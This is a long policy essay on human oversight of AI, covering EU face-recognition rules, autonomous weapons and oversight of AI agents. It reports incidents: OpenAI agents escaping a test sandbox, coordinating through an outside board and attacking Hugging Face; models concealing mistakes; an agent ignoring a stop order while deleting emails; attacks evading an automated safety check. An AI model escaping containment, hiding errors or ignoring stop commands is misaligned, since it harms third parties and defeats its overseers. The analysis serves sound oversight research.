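The EU starts from a ban. Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied to these systems since February 2025, forbids the police to identify people live by their faces or other bodily features in public places. A member state can allow three exceptions, but only by passing a law of its own:

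- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even then, the police may use the system only to confirm the identity of someone they are specifically looking for. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. Then they must ask a court, or an independent administrative authority whose decisions are binding, to authorise the use. The court must find, on objective evidence, that the use is necessary and proportionate, and it considers the limits on time, place and people.

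In a genuine emergency, such as when a child has just disappeared from a station, the police can switch on the cameras without court approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the court refuses, they must stop at once and delete everything, including the results. They must also report each use to the market surveillance and data protection authorities.

Much of what the Met does would probably be illegal under Article 5, because its watchlists are broad and it chooses its own locations. But the court that approves a deployment relies on what the police tell it, since the people the cameras will scan aren't represented. The court also never sees the matches, so it won't notice if officers stop everyone the software flags.

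Recorded footage gets weaker protection. Once the high-risk duties apply in December 2027, police who search it for a particular suspect will need authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. They won't need authorisation to make the first identification of a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. Choudhury's case looks much like this exception, so an equivalent British rule might not have helped him.

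### Exemptions for security and defence

The AI Act excludes military, defence and national security systems, whether a public body or a private company runs them, but only if they serve those purposes exclusively. If an intelligence service passes its face recognition system to the police to investigate ordinary crimes, the system comes under the Act. While it stays with the intelligence service, only national law applies, and outsiders may not know it exists. The EU excludes these systems mainly because its treaties leave national security to the member states.

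India's data protection law has a broader exemption. Section 17 of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 lets the central government exempt any state agency it names from the whole Act. The grounds include the sovereignty and integrity of India, the security of the state and the maintenance of public order. A separate provision lifts most duties, but not the duty to keep data secure, when an organisation processes data to prevent, detect or investigate a crime.

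Kumar's proposal would place the strictest controls on a system that threatens sovereignty or public order, two of his three interests. But section 17 lets the government cite those same interests to exempt the agency using that system from India's main law on personal data. A statute based on his proposal would have to say which rule prevails, and a home ministry helping to draft it would strongly prefer the exemption.

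The constitution still applies to exempt agencies. In *Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017), the Supreme Court held that privacy is a fundamental right and that the state may limit it only through a law, for a legitimate aim and in a proportionate way. To rely on this ruling, however, people must know that an agency holds data about them, and the exemption can take away their right to ask.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

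American policy does not require a human in the loop for lethal weapons, though people often assume it does. The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets by itself once activated, can meet this requirement. American diplomats have explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right amount of judgment differs between weapons and situations.

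Most of the directive's controls apply before a weapon is used in battle. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the forces use them. The directive also requires realistic testing, trained operators and controls that those operators can understand. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review for urgent military need. All of these people work for the same department, which can rewrite the directive at any time.

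Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges a state to determine whether a new weapon would break international law. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result.

An accident in the 2003 Iraq war shows why the amount of human involvement is a poor measure of safety. On 23 March, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile, and the jet's identification signal was not working. The soldiers had to decide whether to fire, and they accepted the classification. A British inquiry found that their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than identifying false alarms.

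Ten days later another Patriot unit killed the pilot of an American F/A-18. *Army of None* (2018), by the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre, describes the sequence. The system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers, without meaning to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and launched by itself. The crew in the earlier incident was in the loop and this one was on the loop, and both failed because they misunderstood what the system was showing or doing. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later criticised the Patriot's largely automatic operation and the training that taught crews to trust the software.

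Requiring slower, more careful approval would not solve this, since a real missile would have killed the crew while they deliberated. Better identification signals, training with false alarms and a rule on when to use automatic mode would have helped more. All three depend on decisions made before the crew went on duty.

### Twenty seconds

Selecting people to kill from a database does not require a decision within seconds. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. He relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Some said that, early in the war, officers spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. The sources also said the army knew the system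 was wrong in about 10% of cases.

The Israeli military denied this account, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently to verify that an attack would comply with international law and the military's own rules.

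Nobody outside the military has been able to settle the dispute. The sources are anonymous but described the practice in detail, and the military has not published the records that could refute their account. Both accounts could be partly true, because a written rule could require analysts to examine each target while officers spend only 20 seconds doing so.

If the sources are right, the arrangement met the strict definition of a human in the loop but was close to worthless. At 20 seconds each, one officer could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Checking for a man's voice would reveal that the software had picked a woman by mistake, but not that it had picked a male civil servant or a man with the same name as a fighter. If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, that would be 3,700 people. The official who approves 200 benefit refusals an hour works at almost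 the same speed, but the claimants can appeal.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic tried to limit how the US military used its models because it was concerned that they might be used in domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that its guidelines already prohibited mass surveillance with AI and letting AI decide by itself to kill someone, but Anthropic thought the guidelines left loopholes. The Pentagon then ended Anthropic's contract, declared the company a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to cut ties with it, and Anthropic sued over the designation (BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* (2026)).

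Each side had a point about who should decide. A company has no democratic mandate to set the rules of war, and an army can't let a supplier switch off its software in the middle of an operation. But if the Pentagon did not intend to do what Anthropic feared, it would have given up little by promising that in the contract. Its own guidelines are weaker than a contract because it can change them without asking anyone.

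A supplier is a poor supervisor because it may see little of what happens on classified networks, it needs the revenue, and a competitor can accept the terms it refuses. Anthropic's resistance mattered because hardly anyone else outside the government could refuse anything.

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, introduced a bill partly in response. Her AI Guardrails Act would ban the government from using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, to apply lethal force without human input, or to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon by itself. This would move the limits from department policy into law, where only Congress could remove them. "Human input" has the same weakness as Kumar's "human interaction", because the officer with 20 seconds per target provides it. The nuclear ban is much clearer, because the decision is rare and momentous enough for someone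 to insist that a real person make it.

### The talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. In 2023 they gave a group of experts until the end of 2026 to work out the elements of an agreement. The group's draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" without specifying how much of either is enough. The phrase combines the American preference for judgment with other countries' preference for control.

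The convention works by consensus, so a single military power can block a treaty. Many states have therefore turned to the General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution, but the resolution isn't binding. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a resolution on further consultations, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. In November 2025, 156 countries voted for a new resolution in an Assembly committee, but this time the United States also voted against it.

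Even under a treaty, states would in practice supervise themselves. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't easily tell from the outside whether a drone needs human approval to attack. A software update could quickly change that, and armies are unlikely to share their source code.

### Whether the state can check itself

Governments give three reasons for keeping supervision of these systems in their own hands, and each is partly right.

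The most obvious reason for the state to supervise itself is secrecy. A wanted man who knows the watch list and the camera's weaknesses can avoid both, and an enemy who knows how a weapon chooses targets can deceive it. But a few trusted outsiders can still review these details without making them public. In Britain, senior judges with access to secret material have to approve most interception warrants after a minister has signed them, and they could approve the use of face recognition in the same way. Spain's interior ministry could show a few outside statisticians the formula for VioGén, its tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, without letting abusers study it.

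Speed matters in missile defence and in the first hours of a kidnapping. The EU's 24-hour rule covers kidnappings, and British judges can review an urgent warrant within three working days. Outsiders cannot approve each missile-defence shot, but they could examine the tests beforehand and the logs afterwards. Very little about a summit watch list is urgent, since the police know the date months in advance.

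The argument from political accountability is harder to answer. A minister can lose her job if the cameras fail, while a judge who refuses permission does not face the voters after an attack. Elected governments ought to decide how much surveillance a country accepts. Political accountability works best when many voters can see the harm. Killings of women whom VioGén rated low risk have put pressure on Spanish ministers. A few innocent men on a watch list have no such influence, and people killed by an air strike in another country cannot vote in the country that carried it out.

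Independent review can also fail. The US court that approves national security surveillance refused only 11 of almost 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. Its defenders reply that it sends many applications back for changes, so the number of refusals understates its influence. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether that is true, which is a problem because the court is meant to reassure them.

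India's own record on telephone interception shows how supervision by officials can fail even with several humans in the loop. A senior civil servant approves each order, and a committee of other senior civil servants reviews it. In 2018 an expert committee under Justice B. N. Srikrishna found that the reviewers met once every two months and faced 15,000 to 18,000 orders at each meeting. If they worked for eight hours without a break, they would have less than two seconds for each order.

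For police systems, Kumar's proposal would also have to require that the supervisor not report to the ministry that deploys the system. The supervisor would need the power to refuse approval, access to the data and enough staff to read what it approves. A judge could authorise cameras like those in Delhi, and an auditor outside the home ministry could test their accuracy and examine who is on the list. Kumar, who ran a defence ministry, may have thought of the state mainly as the protector of sovereignty and public order, but someone must also be able to refuse the state's own requests.

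Armed forces will accept less supervision than this, and some of the limits on it are genuine. The Tornado inquiry was useful partly because the dead airmen were British and the battery was American, so the investigators did not work for the army that had fired. Most people whom a military system kills by mistake have no government that can demand the system's records.

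## AI agents that act faster than people can review

Human-in-the-loop review works best when a system produces one output and a person has time to check it. AI agents rarely work that way. Someone gives an agent a task, and it works out the steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, a database or a command line. One task may take hundreds of actions, and there may be no single output to approve.

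Suppose a city uses an agent to maintain the software of its emergency-call centre. Callers' locations are appearing too slowly on dispatchers' screens, so an engineer tells the agent to fix the problem. The agent takes 300 actions in half an hour. In action 40, it pauses the standby server to update it. In action 210, it restarts the main server to apply a new setting. The city's engineers routinely do both, but the agent has not switched the standby server back on before restarting the main one, so no emergency calls get through for four minutes.

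An engineer could reasonably have approved either action on its own, because the danger came from combining them. She also might not have known what an action was for. When an agent asks to run a script, the request may show only the script's name, not what the script will do.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "cumulative authorisation failure" for an action that looks permitted on its own but completes a series of steps the user has forbidden. In the paper's example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

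### Approving every action

If the engineer must approve all 300 actions, she is in the loop in the strict sense. She would probably stop the agent from deleting the city's call recordings, because that looks dangerous on its own. She would prevent the outage only if she remembered action 40 when she reached action 210. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people typically took 16 seconds to answer an ordinary approval request. At that pace, approving all 300 actions would take her 80 minutes, for a job that takes the agent 30.

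Users of the programming agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users review them carefully. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do programming work, and once in each session it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

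Anthropic published these results to justify asking its users for fewer approvals, and the testers had no project of their own to protect. Independent researchers have found higher refusal rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry oversaw an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. The agent sometimes went beyond what the user had asked for, such as by reading private messages.

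| Experiment | People approving every action | Requests they should have refused | Share they refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers with an ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan | 34 paid participants | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 per session | 13.6% |

The three experiments differ in many ways, but people's tendency to miss rare errors probably explains part of the gap. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were bad. Bad requests would be rare in the call centre, so Anthropic's figure is probably the better guide.

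In one study, people approved fewer unsafe requests when they had better information. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved 55% with an ordinary prompt, but 33% when they also saw the details of the action, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. Another group saw the same facts with a short statement of the combined effect and approved 24%, though the difference between 33% and 24% could be due to chance. For the city, such a statement might be "this will restart the only server now answering calls". But people who saw the statement took about 33 seconds to decide, and at that rate 300 actions would take almost three hours.

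Some users stop reviewing agents' actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request lacked the information the user needed to judge it.

### Approving only the risky actions

If the agent asked only about risky actions, the engineer would have more time to review each one. The agent could read logs and edit minor settings freely, but it would have to ask before restarting the main server. With one request instead of 300, she might well check that the standby server was running. She would still miss any harm that came entirely from actions that looked safe.

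Developers already apply different safeguards to an agent's actions depending on the risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three levels of safeguards in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires a person to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

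Someone has to decide which actions count as risky. In Yan's experiment, participants in one group set their own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They blocked about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% for the group that had to approve every action. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead. They felt no less in control than the others.

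An automated check can sort the commands instead. Anthropic's version, which became the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026, blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the test (89%). The human testers refused only six of the dangerous commands it allowed, so requiring human approval as well would have added almost nothing.

Even after Anthropic improved the automated check, it missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, designed to get past it. The check can also interrupt useful work. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include at least one blocked action, and outsiders can't tell how many of those blocks were necessary. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems, which would include an update to emergency-call software.

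### Approving a plan

The engineer could ask for a plan before the agent changes anything. "Update the standby server, update the main server, restart both" is short enough to read carefully, and she could see that it needs a step to confirm that one server is working before the other goes down. People do seem to read plans, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some of them probably want a different design, so the figure is weaker evidence that they catch dangerous plans.

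An AI agent may depart from a plan after a person has approved it. For example, if a city's agent finds that an update doesn't work on the standby server, it may try something the engineer has not approved. The city could require a new approval for every departure, but small departures are common, and the engineer would soon spend all evening answering requests.

A refusal can also be ambiguous. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that permission systems distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting the whole approach. If the engineer refuses a restart, she needs a way to tell the agent whether she means "not now" or "never". Otherwise the agent may try to get the same result another way.

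### Watching the agent, or checking its work afterwards

With live monitoring, the engineer is on the loop. The agent acts every six seconds on average, so she can't assess each action, but she can watch the number of incoming calls and stop the agent when calls drop to zero. Monitoring this way catches failures that show on a screen, usually after the harm has begun. She would be much less likely to notice the agent copying callers' addresses into a test database.

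As people gain experience with an agent, they tend to move from approving its actions to monitoring it. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on an earlier Anthropic study. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* adds that the share exceeds 40% by about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Resilient Cyber describes this as a deliberate change of strategy. That may be right, but people who use an agent for 750 sessions probably trusted it more to begin with.

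People learn from the mistakes they notice an agent make. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that users grant fewer permissions after an agent has made mistakes. But many errors go unnoticed. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked with a programming agent that sometimes produced faulty code. They readily spotted the fault when a check visibly failed, but when faulty code passed the checks, they often missed the fault and remained highly confident. An engineer in that position would trust the agent more after each fault she missed.

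Reviewing actions afterwards has the same weakness, but it gives the engineer time. The next morning she could read the log and find that actions 40 and 210 had together caused the outage. She could also look for patterns across weeks of work. She could undo any bad settings, but it would be too late to help the people whose calls had failed.

The log must also come from a source other than the agent. *As AI agents grow more autonomous, India faces a safety-regulation test* (Shinde, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected behaviour, including models that concealed mistakes. Hossain and colleagues' design therefore records what the agent's tools did and ignores the agent's own account.

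### Two delays in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities. Shinde describes how the agents escaped their test environment and coordinated through an outside message board. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, later found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

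The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July, four days later, that its own agents were probably responsible. It then moved to contain them. A stop button in OpenAI's offices would have worked at any time, but until then nobody knew there was a reason to press it. One overseer could hardly have read the agents' messages as they arrived, because reading them all at ten seconds each would have taken 194 hours.

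Kumar's proposal would not have covered these agents, because almost all its controls begin at deployment and OpenAI was still testing the agents. A test can harm outsiders if the agents can leave the test environment, so a law on agents would have to cover such tests too.

The second delay was longer. In June an AI agent gained access to non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received a report of this on 10 September, at least 72 days later.

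Those two dates don't show how long it took anyone to notice, or how long it then took to tell the government. A legal deadline for reporting incidents would shorten only the second delay. Shortening the first requires monitoring by the agent's operator or the portal's owner, and opening a file is harder to notice than an outage because everything keeps working.

Hugging Face and the Australian government had to depend on their own security and on whatever the people running the agents noticed and chose to report, because neither could have relied on a human in the agent's loop.

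### Who can stop an agent

In October 2026, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called for "some equivalent of stopping things if they go out of control" and put agents first on his list of what humans must control. The Hindustan Times reports that he also wanted countries to agree on principles for AI as they had for the nuclear industry. A nuclear reactor is easier to stop in one important respect, because its operators know where it is and have instruments that show when it is overheating, whereas many copies of an agent may be running on computers in several countries.

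A stop control can work at several levels. The simplest is an instruction to the agent, which may ignore it. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. The engineer could instead cut the agent off from the city's servers, which works even if the agent ignores instructions. The provider could also switch off the model everywhere, but every customer who relies on it would lose access. Anthropic did this with two models after the US restrictions of June 2026.

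Stopping an agent halfway can also cause harm. If the engineer stops it just after action 40, the standby server stays paused. The call centre would need a tested way to restore the last working setup, and someone on duty who knew how to use it.

Some safeguards can interrupt an agent without anyone noticing a problem first. Claude Code, for example, goes back to asking the user for approval after its automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The city could have a separate program suspend the agent and turn on the standby server whenever incoming calls fell to zero for ten seconds. That would cut the outage from four minutes to well under one, and a person watching a screen might not react that quickly.

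A minister can't act that fast. The emergency powers that Indian officials have considered would help most after an incident, by keeping a faulty agent from causing another. The government would also have to find out what went wrong. Chetan Mangalwedhe, founder of TalentiFi-X, told Shinde that India lacks the people and laboratories to reproduce failures like the one at Hugging Face on models that its banks and ministries are already buying. Until it has them, the government will depend on foreign developers for much of the evidence for any stop order.

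### Moving judgment to before the action

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, think that people should exercise much of their judgment before an agent starts. Reviewing every action defeats the purpose of using an agent, they argue, and reviewing overall patterns comes too late to prevent some harms. The person who delegates the work should write a "normative agenda", a document with four kinds of content. For the call centre it might include:

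- purposes: keep emergency calls answered, and treat faster screens as less important
- limits on authority: leave call recordings alone, and always keep at least one server answering calls
- considerations for cases that the limits don't settle: prefer changes that an engineer can reverse
- escalation triggers: hand over to the engineer if a fault is unfamiliar or the city has a major emergency

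The rule that one server must keep running would have prevented the outage. It applies to the whole system, so it forbids action 210 while the standby server is paused, even though restarting the main server is usually fine. An engineer can write such a rule in advance, without time pressure, and doesn't have to remember action 40 in the middle of the night.

Baum and colleagues describe an agent that answers a research leader's mail and declines meetings for her. It has a good reason each time, but over a week it mostly turns away students who need supervision. After each job, she would compare what the agent did with the agenda and revise the agenda. She would see the pattern only by looking at the refusals together, and could then add a rule that gives students priority.

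People can't foresee everything an agenda should cover. For example, nobody might think to forbid the agent from merging two streets with the same name, which could send an ambulance to the wrong one. Baum and colleagues accept this, so they want people to keep revising the agenda. That is reasonable for a mail assistant, but in an emergency service the first failure could kill someone. The city could reduce this risk by testing the agent on a copy of the system first.

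Yan's experiment suggests another difficulty, since people who could decide in advance mostly chose to wait. But they were ordinary consumers writing four rules in a few minutes, and a city's engineers should do better with more time and knowledge.

Written limits also need software to enforce them. Yan's program sorts an agent's tools into categories so that it can apply users' rules. With a simulated "never" rule for each category, it failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Hossain and colleagues' monitor, which tracks where each file came from, did better. When it could block actions by itself, one agent did something unsafe in 5% of test runs, down from 43%. The tests were small and used prepared scenarios, but they suggest that enforcing a clear limit with software can be more reliable than asking a tired person to notice each violation.

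Baum and colleagues set three conditions for the technology. People must be able to express the agenda as reasons, check the agent's conduct against it, and change that conduct by revising the agenda. The researchers think deployment should wait if existing agents can't meet these conditions for a high-risk use.

### Graduated oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act doesn't define "agent", and Nannini and colleagues found that as of early 2026 the AI Office, the European Commission's body for the Act, had published no guidance specifically on agents. Providers have to work from Article 14, which requires oversight suited to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. This leaves room for graduated oversight, in which human involvement depends on what the agent is about to do. For example, an agent could read logs without asking, change settings that an engineer reviews once a day,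 and restart systems only with her approval.

To set those grades, someone must know everything the agent can do. Nannini and colleagues say the provider's basic task is to make a full inventory of the agent's outside actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. But an inventory lists actions one by one, so it won't reveal dangerous combinations unless someone looks for them. Nannini and colleagues also conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour changes over time in ways that nobody can trace. Their legal analysis and the philosophical analysis by Baum and colleagues both imply that some agents should not yet go into high-risk use.

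Article 14 might not apply to the call-centre agent. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers software that evaluates or classifies emergency calls, and this agent only maintains such software. Kumar's proposal would cover the agent, because a mistake could plainly affect human life.

### Whether a human is still in the loop

Most arrangements for agents keep a human in the loop, in the strict sense, for some actions at most.

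| Arrangement | When a person decides | Human in the loop? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Before each action | Yes |
| Approval of risky actions | Before each action that the system flags | For those actions only |
| Approval of a plan | Before the first action | For the plan, but not for the steps |
| Live monitoring | While the agent works | No, on the loop |
| Review afterwards | After the actions have taken effect | No |
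| Anticipatory oversight | Before the task, and when a trigger applies | Only when a trigger applies |

Baum and Laux classed anticipatory oversight in earlier work as a form of human on the loop, and other researchers speak of a human "over" the loop. It can still count as human oversight under the definition of Gaube and colleagues, which requires people to monitor a system and intervene when necessary. An engineer meets that definition if she responds to the triggers and regularly inspects the agent's work, but not if she writes an agenda and never looks at it again. Even when she meets it, much of her intervention prevents the next mistake instead of the current one.

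Kumar's sentence is a poor rule for this case on either reading. If "human in the loop" has its strict meaning, the city may use the agent only if someone approves all 300 actions, and those approvals would give little protection. If it means only "human interaction", the engineer satisfied it when she typed the task, and the agent may do the rest unsupervised. A statute could instead require a person to approve any action that might interrupt emergency calls or that nobody can undo, and require separate software to enforce limits on all other actions. An inspector could test those limits by giving the agent a forbidden task on a copy of the system and seeing whether the software stops it.

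## Making human oversight effective and assigning responsibility

An inspector can test a software limit by trying to break it, but it is harder to test a person who reviews outputs. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions that an overseer must meet to reduce risk. She must be able to avert the harm, know enough to recognise the danger and choose the right action, have control over her own conduct, and want to reduce the risk. She has only a "pseudo-option" if the stop button doesn't work or her workplace ignores her objections by default. She loses control over her own conduct if the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.

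Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions are together enough to make the overseer morally responsible for the outcome. On this view, an employer who takes away her power to prevent a harm can't fairly blame her for it.

In practice, an overseer needs five things from her employer, and a supervisor could inspect all of them.

| What she needs | What to inspect | How the evidence can mislead |
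|---|---|---|
| Independent information | How often she opens the original file before deciding | She may open it without reading it |
| Time | Time per case, compared with a careful review | A few long reviews can hide hundreds of instant approvals |
| Competence | Share of known errors she catches in tests | Easy tests flatter everyone |
| Authority to refuse | How many of her refusals managers reverse | She may have stopped refusing because they always did |
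| No penalty for refusing | Pay and appraisals of staff who refuse often | Colleagues' disapproval leaves no record |

Human reviewers can stop providing an independent check without their employer noticing if they use AI to do the reviewing. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, mentions a report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI had lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. An overseer who asks a second chatbot to check the first also gains less than she thinks, because different models often make the same mistakes. Bauer cites a comparison of more than 350 language models. On one task, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

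Penalties for refusing an AI output are often unintentional. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs. If an agency pays officials by the number of cases they close, each refusal costs them money, so a supervisor should ask for the targets as well as the training certificates. Gaube and colleagues also offer a template for documenting who monitors what and who may intervene. When they tried it on a hiring system, they found that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other.

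### Why the override rate is not enough

The override rate, the share of outputs that an overseer rejects or changes, is easy to collect but also easy to misread, because overseers with the same rate can leave very different numbers of errors. Suppose a system is wrong in 2% of cases. One overseer catches half of the errors and wrongly changes 1% of the correct outputs. Another catches 90% of the errors and wrongly changes 0.18% of the correct outputs. Both override about 1.98% of outputs, but the first leaves almost as many errors as the system made alone, while the second cuts the error rate to about 0.38%.

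A rejection rate close to zero is just as ambiguous, because the software may be excellent or officials may be afraid of their managers. Requiring a minimum rate would make things worse, since officials could meet it by rejecting correct outputs.

The supervisor has to find out whether the decisions were right. Experts could decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the software's output or the official's decision. The sample should include approvals as well as overrides, because the software errors that the official missed are among the approvals. If experts find no errors in 300 random approvals, the supervisor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all approvals are wrong. Reviewing 300 files at six minutes each takes 30 hours of expert time.

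### Deciding before seeing the output

People who see a system's answer before forming their own tend to use it as a starting point. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants anchored on an algorithm's score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in those decisions.

A hospital could instead have the triage nurse enter her own ranking before the software shows its own. She could then revise hers, and the system would store her first ranking, the software's and her final one. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that making people think before accepting AI advice, for example by having them decide first, reduced their reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so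 a hospital should expect complaints.

When the right answer later becomes known, the supervisor can also use the stored answers to see how often the software moved the nurse from a wrong answer to a right one, and how often it did the opposite. But the nurse has to do the whole job herself, so the hospital saves little time. It could use the method for a random sample of patients, which would also give her regular practice without the software.

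### Seeded test cases

Airports have long tested their baggage screeners with false images. Threat image projection inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1–4% of bags. The screener presses a button if she suspects something. The computer immediately tells her whether the item was false, and if it was, she examines the bag again without it. Many countries require the method, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

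The false images make targets more common, which matters because people miss more targets when they are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that searchers look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. The false images also let the airport measure how many threats each screener catches.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, examined whether the resulting scores are meaningful, using about 1.2 million false images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Reliability is the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from ability instead of luck. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum, as long as the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than 10% of them on average.

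A score that affects someone's job should have a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9. Making a test *k* times as long raises its reliability from *r* to *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Reaching 0.8 would therefore take about 170 images, and reaching 0.9 nearly 390.

The scores also predicted how well screeners did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. That is good evidence that seeding measures a useful skill, though an earlier study found a modest correlation in one set of data and none in another. One weakness is that the false images can be unrealistic. In Riz à Porta and colleagues' study, screeners judged that 34% of them contained visible artefacts or showed an unrealistic scenario. Screeners who learn to recognise fakes may score well without getting better at finding bombs.

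Seeding would suit the welfare official who decides 29,000 cases a month. If 1% of her cases were seeded, she would see 100 seeded cases in less than two weeks. A child protection worker with 20 cases a day would need about eight months to see that many, even if 3% were seeded, so an agency would learn more by giving her a separate test.

The airport method would need some changes. The software must intercept every seeded refusal, whichever button the official presses, so that none reaches a real claimant. The airport score counts only the threats caught, so an official who rejected every output would score 100%. The agency should therefore also include outputs it knows are correct and measure how many the official wrongly changes. Because the agency would be tempted to choose easy errors, the supervisor should supply some of the cases, preferably based on mistakes the system has made.

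### Rotation and safe defaults

EU rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) found little support for such a strict limit. In a laboratory, screeners who worked for an hour without stopping detected threats as well as those who took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes. In a four-month study at an airport, the share of threats screeners caught fell over time only when they had to examine many images per minute. Buser suggests that sessions of 30 to 40 minutes might be acceptable.

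Rotating overseers therefore does not solve the problem of excessive speed, because an official who has 18 seconds per case would still have 18 seconds after a break. Rotating them into jobs where they work without the AI system might help more, because it would maintain their skills, but this is a guess.

A deployer also needs to plan for an overseer who doesn't respond. Many trains brake automatically if the driver stops responding to a regular signal. An AI system can have a similar default, set to the outcome that does the least harm. For example, a station gate stays open if no officer confirms the match, a claimant's benefit continues until an official has read her file, and a patient whom no nurse has reviewed within ten minutes moves up the queue. Support for such defaults comes more from engineering practice than from trials with AI systems, and they can fail if staff rely on them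 too often. If half the patients in the queue become urgent by default, the ranking is useless. A supervisor should count how many requests expire without a response, and let one expire on purpose to check what the system does.

### The AI Handler

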